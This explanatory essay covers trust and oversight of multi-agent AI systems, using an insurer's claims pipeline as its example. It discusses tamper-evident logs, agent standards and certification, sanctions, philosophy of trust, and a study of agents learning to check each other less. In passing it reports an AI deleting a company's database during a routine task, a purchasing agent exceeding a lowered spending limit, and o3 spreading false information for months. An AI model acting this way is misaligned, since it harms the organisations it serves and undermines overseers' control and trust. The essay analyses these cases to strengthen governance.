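A log is also weak evidence if someone can edit it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before. The fingerprint comes from SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a number that is practically unique to it. In simplified form:

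fingerprint of record n = SHA-256(content of record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

If someone changes the amount in the triage record from 480 to 180 dollars, the fingerprints of that record and all later ones no longer match. But someone who controls the entire log could recalculate them all, so the insurer should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place that neither the agents nor their developers can change. Sharif's format also allows digital signatures.

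### Three ways tracing fails

Tracing often fails because records are missing or scattered. If all fifty copies write to the log as "triage agent", the auditor may be unable to tell which version made the error. If each agent keeps its own log under a different claim number, she has to guess which entries belong together. Recording each copy's version and using the same claim number in every log solves both problems.

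Sometimes the record is complete but the decisive step is unclear. Suppose the insurer had let the assessment agent see the attachments, and the agent had still failed to notice that the triage agent added the wrong bill. Correcting either step would have prevented the wrong payment, so both meet the auditor's test. Reid and colleagues treat this as another record-keeping problem, which seems too hopeful, because a perfect log would still show two faults. The insurer has to decide who is responsible for what, and it should do so in advance. It might hold the owner of the assessment agent responsible for every missed exclusion, whatever the triage agent wrote.

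A failure may also have no single decisive step. Suppose two housemates have separate policies and each claims 180 dollars for the contents of the same freezer. The triage agents open two claims because the names and policy numbers differ. Each assessment is correct under its own policy, but the insurer pays twice for the same food. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and say the failure can be attributed only to all the participating agents together. Because no single agent's owner has much to correct, the pipeline as a whole also needs an owner, such as the claims director, who could add a check for two claims from one address.

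### When another organisation's agents join

If the insurer starts covering freezer repairs and collects quotes from repair firms' agents in an online marketplace, it cannot read those agents' logs, assign them owners or suspend them. Reid and colleagues compare this situation to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. The flight is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

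For agents, such a framework needs some shared infrastructure and a participation agreement between the organisations. The agreement sets out each party's obligations, how it must configure its agents, who is liable for what and how the parties settle disputes. The infrastructure carries messages and provides common formats, identities and monitoring. In some cases the participants draw up the rules together. Thirteen banks, for instance, took part in a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift to improve fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

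In other cases a mediating party, such as the marketplace, sets the terms. It can suspend a repair firm's agent within seconds, faster than a committee of rivals could. But it has its own interests. If the marketplace also runs a repair business, Reid and colleagues would treat its agents like those of any other participant. The other repair firms might reasonably object that the marketplace would be judging cases in which it has a stake.

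Agents that share a message format can still interpret the same word differently. The insurer's agent might mark a quote "approved", meaning that the price is acceptable, while the repair firm's agent reads "approved" as an order and sends a technician. Each agent has acted correctly by its own company's definitions. The agreement should therefore define such words and say whose interpretation prevails in a dispute.

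Mistakes about authority are also harder to undo between organisations. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware. A few days into the negotiation, the company realises it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, then closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the transaction. Between companies, the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. To prevent this, both agents could exchange a structured statement of the terms before committing, which the buyer's software would check against the current limit. A cooling-off period would also give people time to step in.

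Investigators tracing a failure between companies have to combine records from each of them. Each participant can sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its version of events, though it doesn't prove that the action happened. If the insurer's signed record shows that it sent "price acceptable" and the repair firm's shows that it received "order confirmed", the records clearly conflict, and investigators can use a log kept by the marketplace to settle the matter.

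There is little practical experience with this, because in many current deployments one side is still human. For example, Pactum's software negotiates for the retailer Walmart, but people negotiate for the suppliers. The framework is plausible because similar ones work between companies, but no one has shown that it works between agents.

### Gaps that no single organisation can close

Some parts of such a framework do not exist yet, and an insurer cannot build them alone. An agent on the open internet may present a credential, but the credential means little unless its issuer is widely trusted. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, solved a similar problem for websites by issuing the certificates that let a browser check which site it has reached. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and no organisation with both the standing and the funding to create one.

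Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider, because nobody can notify everyone who might check it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months. Vendors may also build incompatible identity systems, so two companies that both follow good practice could still be unable to check each other's agents.

Without reliable identities, one party can pose as many. Security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals, or roughly 88 agents each. If a repair firm registered 88 agents that praised one another's work, an insurer's agent that counts recommendations would conclude that the firm was popular. If every identity were linked to a verified principal, the marketplace could count the 88 opinions as one.

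Monitoring has a similar gap. Each insurer can see that its own repair quotes have risen, but only someone with a view of the whole market can see that every repair firm's agent has raised its prices together with the others. A marketplace's operator can watch for this among its own users, but nobody can do so across the open internet.

### Standards for agents in 2026

Standards bodies have begun work on these problems, but most of it is voluntary or unfinished. NIST, the US government's standards agency, launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. It plans to produce voluntary guidelines, help remove barriers to common protocols and research how agents can prove their identity. It took comments until April on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. This work has not yet produced a standard that an insurer could require its suppliers to meet.

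Companies can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards organisations published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. A certificate shows that the insurer has a sound process for approving agents, but not that the payment agent works. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) similarly notes that broad frameworks such as this one do not by themselves provide technical testing. The point is fair, although Drata sells compliance software that supports a rival, more specific standard.

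AIUC-1 is a certification standard that applies to particular agent systems. Accredited outside auditors examine the controls, and AIUC runs technical tests and then issues the certificate. The July 2026 version includes outside tests, at least every three months, of whether an agent can misuse its tools. A company must also decide which changes to a system need approval and name someone accountable for each. myctrl.tools' *E015 Log model activity*, a third-party copy of one requirement, lists activity logging as mandatory.

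Other parts of AIUC-1 are looser than a buyer might expect. It divides controls into those a company "should" implement and those it "may" implement. Giving each agent a unique, verifiable identity is only a "may", and so is separating duties across systems. A buyer who cares about tracing would therefore need to ask which optional controls the certificate covered.

AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in certification. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes AIUC as a venture-backed start-up and advises buyers to examine the scheme's structure and governance before giving its certificates much weight. AIUC also warns that a certificate does not guarantee safety or relieve the firm using the agent of responsibility, and that relying on a few assessors could make many firms wrongly confident in the same way.

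Sharif found no standard for how autonomous agents should log their activities, although the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging. Sharif's own log format is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The August version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. There is more agreement on the aims. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

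### Sanctions and short-lived agents

Human rules rest partly on sanctions, and these are the weakest part of the comparison with agents. Suppose a repair firm gains 300 dollars whenever it inflates a quote. A sanction deters it if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

chance of detection × cost of the sanction > gain from cheating

If the marketplace catches one inflated quote in five, and a suspension costs the firm 5,000 dollars in lost business, the expected loss from each inflated quote is 1,000 dollars, and cheating is unprofitable unless it earns more than that. But if the firm can return under a new name for 50 dollars, a suspension costs it at most 50 dollars, and the expected loss falls to 10 dollars. The cost of a new identity therefore limits how much a sanction can deter, so the marketplace needs to make identities hard to replace before it can rely on sanctions.

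The calculation doesn't work for the agent itself. A payment agent that runs for ten minutes will shut down however it behaves, so it loses nothing if it is suspended. Designers of older normative systems could build agents that weighed a fine against a gain, but an insurer can't count on a language model to do so.

Suspension, like demotion, still limits the harm an agent can do. The operator of AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment, banned OpenAI's o3 after it had spread false information for months. The ban worked, but it came after the damage was done and applied only to that platform.

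Deterrence makes more sense when it falls on the organisation behind the agent. A repair firm outlasts each of its agents and has money and a reputation to lose. If the marketplace fines the firm for every inflated quote, whether or not anyone there intended it, the firm has a reason to test and monitor its agents. The fine must be large enough to outweigh the profit the firm keeps from cheating that the marketplace misses. Fines will reduce cheating but not end it, because the firm cannot rule out every strategy an agent might find during a negotiation.

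Roles, separate permissions, records and named owners carry over to agents fairly well, because none of them depends on fear. Some work better with agents than with people. An organisation can log everything an agent reads and writes, which few employees would accept, and it can correct fifty copies of an agent far faster than it can retrain fifty clerks.

The unwritten practices that human organisations rely on transfer poorly to AI agents. When employees want to put pressure on an employer without striking, they sometimes "work to rule", doing exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more. Work then slows or stops, so written rules alone evidently don't account for how well organisations run. The accounts department also depends on a clerk who rings a supplier because an invoice looks odd, though no procedure requires it. Reid and colleagues note that an agent does not automatically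 know an organisation's standards of conduct, and may struggle to balance them against its other instructions even when it is given them. The insurer can require an agent to stop and ask a person whenever a claim mentions medicine, but only if somebody has thought of medicine beforehand.

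## The case against engineering trust

Limits, approvals, track records and shared rules are meant to give an organisation good reason to rely on its agents. Some critics think designers are wrong to make trust their goal. Others argue that nobody can trust software at all, and many security engineers regard trust as a weakness to remove from a system. An insurer could accept much of this criticism and still keep its agents' spending caps, but it might have to change how it describes the agents and how much paperwork it requires for them.

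### Trustworthiness before trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls having more trust a "stupid aim". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernie Madoff trusted too much. O'Neill would rather people trusted the trustworthy and nobody else, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. She might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. An insurer that surveys customers on whether they trust its claims agents, and aims to raise the figure from half to 70 per cent, would be seeking more trust without distinguishing what customers trust the agents to do.

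O'Neill also points out that trust is something other people give, so the insurer cannot build it for them. The insurer can only be trustworthy and offer evidence of this that they can use. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which is good evidence that it means what it says.

The insurer could do something similar by promising 50 dollars to every customer whose claim its agents wrongly reject. If it handles 10,000 claims a year and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, the promise costs at most 5,000 dollars. At 10 per cent, it could cost 50,000. An insurer with careless agents would be reluctant to make this promise, so customers can learn more from it than from a friendly advertisement. But it works less well than the sock shop's promise, because a wrong rejection is harder for a customer to notice than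 a hole in a sock.

Publishing more information would not necessarily help a customer whose claim was refused. In O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing note on companies, O'Neill argues that transparency only puts material in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot assess it. The customer would learn more from two plain sentences explaining which part of the policy excluded her claim than from the full logs of three agents.

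Bartoletti and Dawson make a similar argument in *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026. They want trust to be "earned rather than engineered", and object to agents that mirror a user's emotions or suggest empathy they do not have. Such an agent may persuade people in the moment, but the trust it wins will not survive scrutiny, and it can turn into dependency when users cannot tell whose interests the agent serves. Bartoletti and Dawson prefer agents whose behaviour people can understand and anticipate, and that admit uncertainty.

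Their method for earning trust still involves a lot of engineering. They ask for clear limits on what an agent can do, an easy way to override it, and logs and audits designed in from the start. Both work for Wipro, a technology services company, and they present these measures as a way to make autonomy safer to scale. They object to persuasion. An insurer could meet most of their demands with the limits and records it already has.

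### Ten conditions for deserved trust

Alglave also holds that only the user can grant trust and designers can at most offer justifications for relying on a system. Alglave lists ten such justifications, called trust pillars, and illustrates them with a grandmother who renews her passport through an AI system. The last column of the table applies the pillars to an insurance claim.

| Condition | Renewing a passport | Claiming for spoiled food |
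|---|---|---|
| Suitability | The application reaches the passport office and nobody else | The claim reaches the insurer and nobody else |
| Provenance | She can show that she made the application | The customer can show that she made the claim |
| Checkability | Someone can check the application against the official requirements | Someone can check the decision against the policy |
| Relevance | The system uses only the facts and images it needs | The agents see only what this claim requires |
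| Accountability | The passport office owns the process and can intervene | The claims director owns the pipeline and can pause it |
| Delegation limits | The system does not quietly start collecting other data | No agent gains authority when it receives a task |
| Legibility | She can understand the requirements and next steps | The customer can see which document is missing |
| Contestability | She has a practical way to challenge a rejection | The customer can ask a person to reconsider |
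| Redress | She has a practical way to get an error corrected | The insurer pays what it owed, with interest |
| Survivability | Staff handle the application by hand if the system fails | Claims handlers take over if the agents fail |

Engineers cannot supply all of these. Alglave notes that redress needs support from the law and accountability needs support from the organisation. Contestability is also harder to provide with several agents. If the triage agent recorded the wrong date and the insurer reruns only the assessment, the customer will get the same rejection. Whoever hears her challenge must be able to check the original form.

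A customer can check some of the conditions herself, such as whether she can reach a person, but she depends on an auditor or regulator to check delegation limits. The passport examples also set no standard for accuracy. A system could have all ten features and still wrongly reject one claim in ten, so the insurer also needs evidence of reliability.

### Relying on a machine without trusting it

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguishes trust, which means relying on someone's goodwill, from relying only on their habits. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier observes that they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Trust often mixes with other kinds of reliance. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep the food safe, and also trust him not to want her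 harmed.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to argue that nobody can trust AI. People can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system has no goodwill towards them, and they cannot hold it responsible for breaking a commitment. It can therefore disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan compares this to an employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can rely on him but have no reason to trust him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medical software.

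Another version of the argument is based on commitments. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) follow the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who holds that trusting someone means believing that she has a commitment and relying on her to meet it. They tie honesty to trust in this sense and conclude that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

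Agents do make promises, however. A customer service agent might write "I'll check on your claim tomorrow" even though it stops running when the chat ends. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent has no means to keep. It considers the agent's tools and whether the agent can act after its turn, schedule future actions, remember earlier sessions and create obligations for third parties. An insurer can compare a promise with what its agent can do, without deciding whether software can really commit itself to anything. If the agent can't keep the promise, the insurer can block it, or keep it by having ordinary software create a task for the next day.

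Buechner and Tavani argued that people can trust a whole multi-agent system of humans and software, including its artificial agents. Ryan replies that someone who uses the auction site eBay trusts the company and its staff, but only relies on its algorithms. Ryan adds that calling the software trustworthy would divert responsibility from the people who develop and use it, and would rather speak of reliable AI and trustworthy organisations than "trustworthy AI".

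Several philosophers reject this conclusion. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can trust objects by relying on them without stopping to wonder whether they will work. A climber trusts her rope in this way. If the rope is old, she wants to know its history, and the manufacturer's goodwill is irrelevant. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, identify two assumptions behind the objection, one about how trust in AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether the word "trust" applies literally, and argue that rejecting either assumption is enough to answer the objection.

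Betrayal may also be too strict a test of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* quotes Baier's own remark that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down". But this weaker test does little to show that software can be trusted, since letting someone down in Baier's sense still involves more than failing to work.

An insurer that replaced "trust" with "reliance" in every policy document would still need the same caps, checkpoints and logs. Ryan's point about responsibility matters more than the choice of word. An insurer that advertises a "trustworthy agent" and then blames the agent for a wrong rejection misleads its customers both times, which is a reason to strengthen human governance.

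Baier also helps explain why agents need explicit limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions, because nobody entrusted her with the decor. Baier says that normal people can pick up cues about where their discretion ends. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database during a routine task evidently did not pick up such cues.

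### Confidence that outruns reliability

People who stop questioning a system may miss its failures, especially when designers have raised their confidence by means unrelated to performance. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, recommend accuracy, privacy protection and clear explanations, but also a memorable name, eye contact and polite smiles. They cite a Cornell University study that found varying a voice's volume and tone made listeners more inclined to believe it. They also say that higher trust reduces the need for measures to control risk.

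That last step would be reasonable if trust always followed trustworthiness, and Mo and colleagues themselves distinguish the two. But a smile can make a claims handler trust an agent more without making the agent any more accurate. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes reduced checking as a risk that the party who relies on others accepts as part of its work budget. If checks catch every error and the insurer cannot recover wrong payments, then:

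expected loss = unchecked payments × error rate × average payment

Suppose the insurer makes 10,000 payments a year of 180 dollars each, and one in 200 is wrong. If staff check half of them, the insurer can expect to lose 4,500 dollars a year (5,000 unchecked payments × 0.005 × 180 dollars). If a reassuring voice leads staff to check only one in ten, the expected loss rises to 8,100 dollars, even though the agent works as before.

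The same calculation applies when staff check less because governance looks better than it is, such as when a certificate covers few controls or a checkpoint's reviewer is overloaded. This objection therefore counts against weak oversight as well as persuasive design, and the insurer should tell staff what each control failed to catch in tests.

### What zero trust removes and what it moves

Many security engineers go further and assume that no user, device or program deserves trust by default. In traditional company networks, machines tended to accept requests from any account that had logged in, so an intruder who got past the login could often move around freely. Under an approach called zero trust, requests from inside the network get no special treatment. Software checks who or what is making each request, whether they have permission for it, and whether the circumstances look normal.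 It then grants only the access needed, usually for a short time.

An insurer that adopted this approach would apply it even to agents it built. The payment gateway already checks every payment. The software that delivers messages would likewise check that a claim record came from a particular copy of the triage agent, that nobody altered the record on the way, and that this copy had permission to work on the claim.

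The name "zero trust" exaggerates what this achieves. The insurer no longer relies on the payment agent to stay within its limit, but it now relies on the gateway, the approval record, the service that issues identities and the employees who write the rules. Thompson's point about the unseen tools behind a program, which V and colleagues apply to agents, also applies to the gateway. The insurer could add a second system to verify the gateway, but it would then have to rely on that system.

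Moving trust from the agents to the gateway is usually worthwhile, because the gateway is easier to test. However, it also concentrates the risk. If an intruder can edit the approval record, every copy of the payment agent can send money to the wrong people while passing every check.

Checks on identity and permission do not establish whether a message is true, so some trust is still needed. A wrong date from the triage agent would still pass these checks.

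### Accountability that gets in the way

These critics give the insurer no reason to remove its 500-dollar cap, which works however people feel about the agents and takes none of a reviewer's time. But O'Neill does challenge governance. She recalls a midwife who told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. She thinks many accountability systems distract people from difficult work by making them tick boxes, and so undermine the trustworthiness they should secure. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her research, describes her as sceptical of excessive regulations that try to enforce transparency and accountability.

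Agents' actions can be logged automatically, but people still have to read the logs, update the register and justify their decisions. A reviewer at an insurer who spends four minutes on each claim can examine 75 in five hours. If the insurer adds a two-minute form, she must either examine only 50 or read each claim less carefully. The form is worth having if an investigator will use it to find mistakes, but it makes the review worse if its main purpose is to show a regulator that a review took place.

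O'Neill accepts that companies need law and regulation, but in the 2017 briefing note she warns that too much regulation encourages a culture in which employees comply with the rules and do nothing more. She prefers one in which they also check whether colleagues meet standards and challenge those who do not. At the insurer, such an employee might ring the customer about the rejected insulin claim even after noticing that the agents had followed every rule.

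## Whether trust can be measured

An insurer that follows O'Neill's advice to trust only the trustworthy needs to know whether its staff trust the claims agents too much or too little. To find out, it must compare how far staff rely on the agents with how often the agents are right. The other views need figures too. Someone who relies on fixed limits wants to know whether any payment bypassed the gateway, and someone who relies on human approval wants to know how many bad payments the reviewers stop. Promotion by track record depends on an error rate, and sanctions deter cheating only if the marketplace detects enough of it.

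The insurer could survey people about how much they trust the agents. It could also use logs to measure how often people check the agents' work and how often the agents check one another's. Error rates describe the system itself, so they measure trustworthiness rather than trust.

Stated trust, checking rates and error rates can differ widely without contradicting one another. Suppose 80 per cent of claims handlers say they trust the assessment agent, handlers open the original form for one claim in ten, and the agent gets one claim in 50 wrong. Opening one in ten may be enough if handlers mostly choose flood claims, where the agent makes most of its mistakes, but if they choose at random, about nine in ten of the errors will go unchecked.

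### What people say about AI and what they do

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system's answers" and averaging their responses into a score. These surveys can reveal doubts that staff do not act on. But a general question about "AI" may make one person think of a chatbot and another of a fraud detector, so their responses are weak evidence of whether they trust a triage agent.

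The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), one of the largest studies of this kind, is based on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Desmarais (2025) reports that only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI. Yet 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, according to TechInformed, and nearly half admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy.

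People therefore seem to rely on AI more than their stated trust suggests. But the two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 46 per cent describes the whole sample and the 66 per cent only employees. An employee who pastes an unchecked paragraph into an internal email also risks very little, so she has shown little trust by Mayer and colleagues' definition. The employees were also describing their own behaviour, which nobody observed.

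The level of stated trust also depends on what researchers ask and whom they count. UNLEASH (2025) reports that another trust figure from the same study fell from 63 per cent in 2022 to 56 per cent in 2025. The study's comparisons over time cover only 17 of the 47 countries. An insurer tracking its staff's trust should ask the same question of the same group each year.

More recent surveys find large differences in trust within companies. In August 2026, the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8 per cent of the executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of employees who managed nobody. Peck notes that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions. The gap still matters to an insurer,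 because its directors decide how much autonomy the agents get, while its claims handlers see the individual files.

Surveys can also ask what work people delegate to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, which makes it more representative than a panel of volunteers. One in five respondents said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team had once given to a colleague or contractor. Handing over a whole task is stronger evidence of reliance than a rating on a trust scale, although a worker may do it because her manager told her to.

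Logs don't rely on people's memory, but they need careful reading too. The software company SAS commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers about agents and other AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that respondents' main reason for overriding an AI's decision was that it had not explained its answer well enough, which they cited more than twice as often as a wrong answer. If an insurer's override rate falls, the reason may just be that its agents have started to write more convincing explanations.

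Logs are most useful for showing whether people check more where the agents are worse. A handler who opens 5 per cent of food claims and 60 per cent of flood claims may have well-calibrated trust if the agent is nearly always right about food and often wrong about floods. Another handler who opens 20 per cent of each could have the same overall rate and much worse judgement. Opening the right files does not prove that a handler notices the mistakes in them, so an insurer also needs to plant errors to test whether handlers catch them.

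### An escape game for agents

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses the cost of checking to measure how far agents trust one another. The idea comes from experimental economics, where researchers judge how much people trust by what they will risk rather than what they say. In a well-known game, one player can send money to a stranger, the experimenters multiply it, and the stranger decides how much to send back.

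In Chen's game, four agents called A, B, C and D are locked in a room. Each has its own arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form the password that opens the door. Each agent knows the answer to its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees only a public record of which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself.

Every agent starts with four coins. In each round it can do one of three things:

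- pass;
- pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently;
- volunteer a password, relying on its teammates' answers for any puzzle it has not checked.

If the password is right, all the surviving agents escape with their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that checks all three other puzzles can be sure of the password, but it has one coin left and may have waited too long, while one that checks nothing keeps its coins but depends on its teammates to survive.

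Agents A, B and C all ran on the model that Chen was testing. D was a script, so Chen could decide in advance which games it would get wrong. The other agents were never told when D had made a mistake. They could infer it only when two agents endorsed different answers to D's puzzle, or when a volunteer died.

A simple count of checks would confuse trust with temperament. Even with teammates they knew nothing about, agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made about six checks a game, and those running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini about two. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which could reason normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. The ordinary version carried a running summary from game to game. The measure is:

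change in trust = checks per game with a reliable partner − checks per game with no history

A negative result means that the agents have learned to check less. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the change was 1.33 − 4.86 = −3.53 checks per game, a drop of 73 per cent.

| Model | No history | D always right | Change | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
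| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models learned to check much less. Flash hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is uncertain, because Chen's main table marks its drop as statistically significant but the appendix describes it as not significant.

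The agents checked more when D had a bad record, which counts against one explanation Chen considers, that they had merely learned that checks use a lot of resources. In that case they would have checked less whatever D did. They also had not become better at the puzzles, which were equally easy in every condition. One Opus agent's stated reason to stop checking was that D's team had escaped quickly several times in a row.

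The count includes checks on every teammate, so it is less clear whom the agents had learned to trust. About 24 per cent of Opus's checks were on D's puzzle when there was no history, and about 12 per cent when D was reliable. Checks on D therefore fell from roughly 1.2 per game to 0.2. Only about one of the 3.5 checks that Opus dropped concerned D, and the rest concerned other copies of Opus. The measure seems to capture trust in a team that keeps succeeding more than trust in one partner.

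### What happens after a failure

To see how trust breaks, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then wrongly for two. Opus's checks rose from 1.33 to 2.51 per game, and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. These averages leave out the games in which D was wrong, so they reflect what the agents remembered from earlier games rather than a conflict in the current one.

A single mistake in the first game affected the models differently. Opus and GPT-5.1 still came to check less than with a stranger, but more than with a flawless partner. The ten correct games that followed did not reduce Gemini Pro's checking of D. Sonnet made 2.19 checks a game, almost the same as with a flawless partner. That does not fit Chen's general statement that an early failure leaves checking well above that level.

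The models also differed in where they directed their checks after that one mistake. GPT-5.1 raised the share going to D's puzzle from 7 to 48 per cent, and Gemini Pro from 3 to 28 per cent. Opus and Sonnet kept theirs at about a quarter, as if any of the four agents might be at fault. In a company, this second approach would raise costs across the whole system when only one part had failed, though it would be more likely to find a mistake elsewhere.

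Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. The extra checks became rarer as D kept answering correctly, but for most models they did not disappear within the eleven games. The timing of the failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D's puzzle when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent when D failed in games 1 and 5, even though one of those failures was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 per cent.

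Chen suggests that when D fails twice in a row, an agent writes "D is unreliable" in its summary of past games, while two scattered failures rarely form so clear a pattern. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, at 2.1 per game for Sonnet and about 2.2 for Opus, so clustering the failures changed whom the agents suspected but had little effect on how much they checked.

This kind of trust depends on memory. If an insurer starts every claim with an empty context to protect customers' privacy, its agents are much like Chen's memoryless ones. Its assessment agent cannot learn over a month that the triage agent has become less reliable, so the insurer has to notice that itself and change the amount of checking for every copy.

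### The model that kept checking

An agent that never stops checking can do badly, as Flash did in the games where Chen made D unreliable. It averaged 5.61 checks a game and seldom volunteered a password, and its agents survived only 44 per cent of the time. Of those that died, 99 per cent died because nobody had volunteered a password and 1 per cent because they had given a wrong one. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.87 checks a game, survived 84 per cent of the time, and finished with the most coins in every scenario.

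Chen concludes that a rule requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right wherever delay does harm, but delay is unusually deadly in the game, where each round without a volunteer kills someone. When an insurer takes an extra day over a 180-dollar claim, the delay only annoys a customer. Much heavier checking would be sensible before the insurer releases medical records.

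The link between trust and survival is also weaker than the contrast between Flash and GPT-5.1 suggests. Gemini Pro cut its checks by 76 per cent with a reliable partner and GPT-5.4-mini cut them by far less, yet both survived about 74 per cent of the time once D became unreliable. Gemini Pro averaged 3.79 coins per agent per game when nothing went wrong, but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71. An organisation that expects frequent failures might reasonably prefer Sonnet's steadier results.

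Chen ran each model just five times with a reliable D and ten times on each schedule of failures, so the differences between models are only descriptive. The puzzles were one- and two-digit sums, far simpler than reading an insurance policy, and D followed a script, whereas a real partner would adapt. The three companies have since released newer models, which may not behave like the six that Chen tested.

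The method will probably stay useful for longer than the numbers, because it needs only a check that uses some of the agent's resources, a partner whose record the tester controls and a version of the agent without memory. An insurer that lets its agents remember past claims could deduct a little of the assessment agent's computing budget each time it opens an original form. The insurer could then give the agent wrong triage records on a schedule and see whether the agent opened more forms.

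### Scores for a whole system

Other researchers want a score for the entire system. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, review work on trust, risk and security management for multi-agent systems and propose several. Their trustworthiness score is:

T = (C + R + I) ÷ S

C is credibility, or how accurate the agent's outputs are. R is reliability, or how consistently it performs over time. I is its alignment or rapport with the user. S is self-orientation, or how much the agent pursues its own goals instead of the user's.

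Dividing by S makes the score too sensitive to small differences in S. Suppose the insurer rates each factor from 0 to 1. An agent with C = 0.9, R = 0.9, I = 0.6 and S = 0.2 scores 12, while a much less accurate agent with C = 0.5, R = 0.5, I = 0.6 and S = 0.1 scores 16. The insurer would surely prefer the more accurate agent. The difference between 0.1 and 0.2 decides the result, but it is unclear how anyone would measure a payment agent's self-orientation that finely.

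A second formula combines separate scores for trustworthiness, explainability, user-centred performance and coordination:

overall score = sum of (weight × score) across the four qualities

The four scores use a common scale, and the organisation chooses the weights. If each weight is a quarter, a pipeline that scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85 gets 0.85 overall. So does one that scores 0.60 for trustworthiness but 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 for the rest. Raza and colleagues warn that a single number can hide specific weaknesses, and advise publishing the breakdown beside it.

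Their two best-known proposals are narrower. Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE) combines how often an agent chooses the right tool with how correctly it fills in the request. How the two are combined matters here as well. If the payment agent picks the right tool 98 per cent of the time but enters the right details only half the time, averaging the two gives 74 per cent. Multiplying them gives 49 per cent, which is much closer to the share of requests that would work.

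The Component Synergy Score (CSS) measures how well agents' actions complement each other by counting or weighting the effective interactions between them. Raza and colleagues describe it in words but don't settle what makes an interaction effective. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) attributes CSS to a different framework and divides it into the rate at which one component makes effective use of another's output and the rate at which components conflict.

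By that definition, the claims pipeline could score well while failing. If the triage agent records the wrong date and the assessment agent bases its whole decision on it, one agent has used the other's output without conflict. If the assessment agent challenged the date, it would add a conflict. A company that rewarded its developers for a high CSS might therefore end up with agents that agree too easily.

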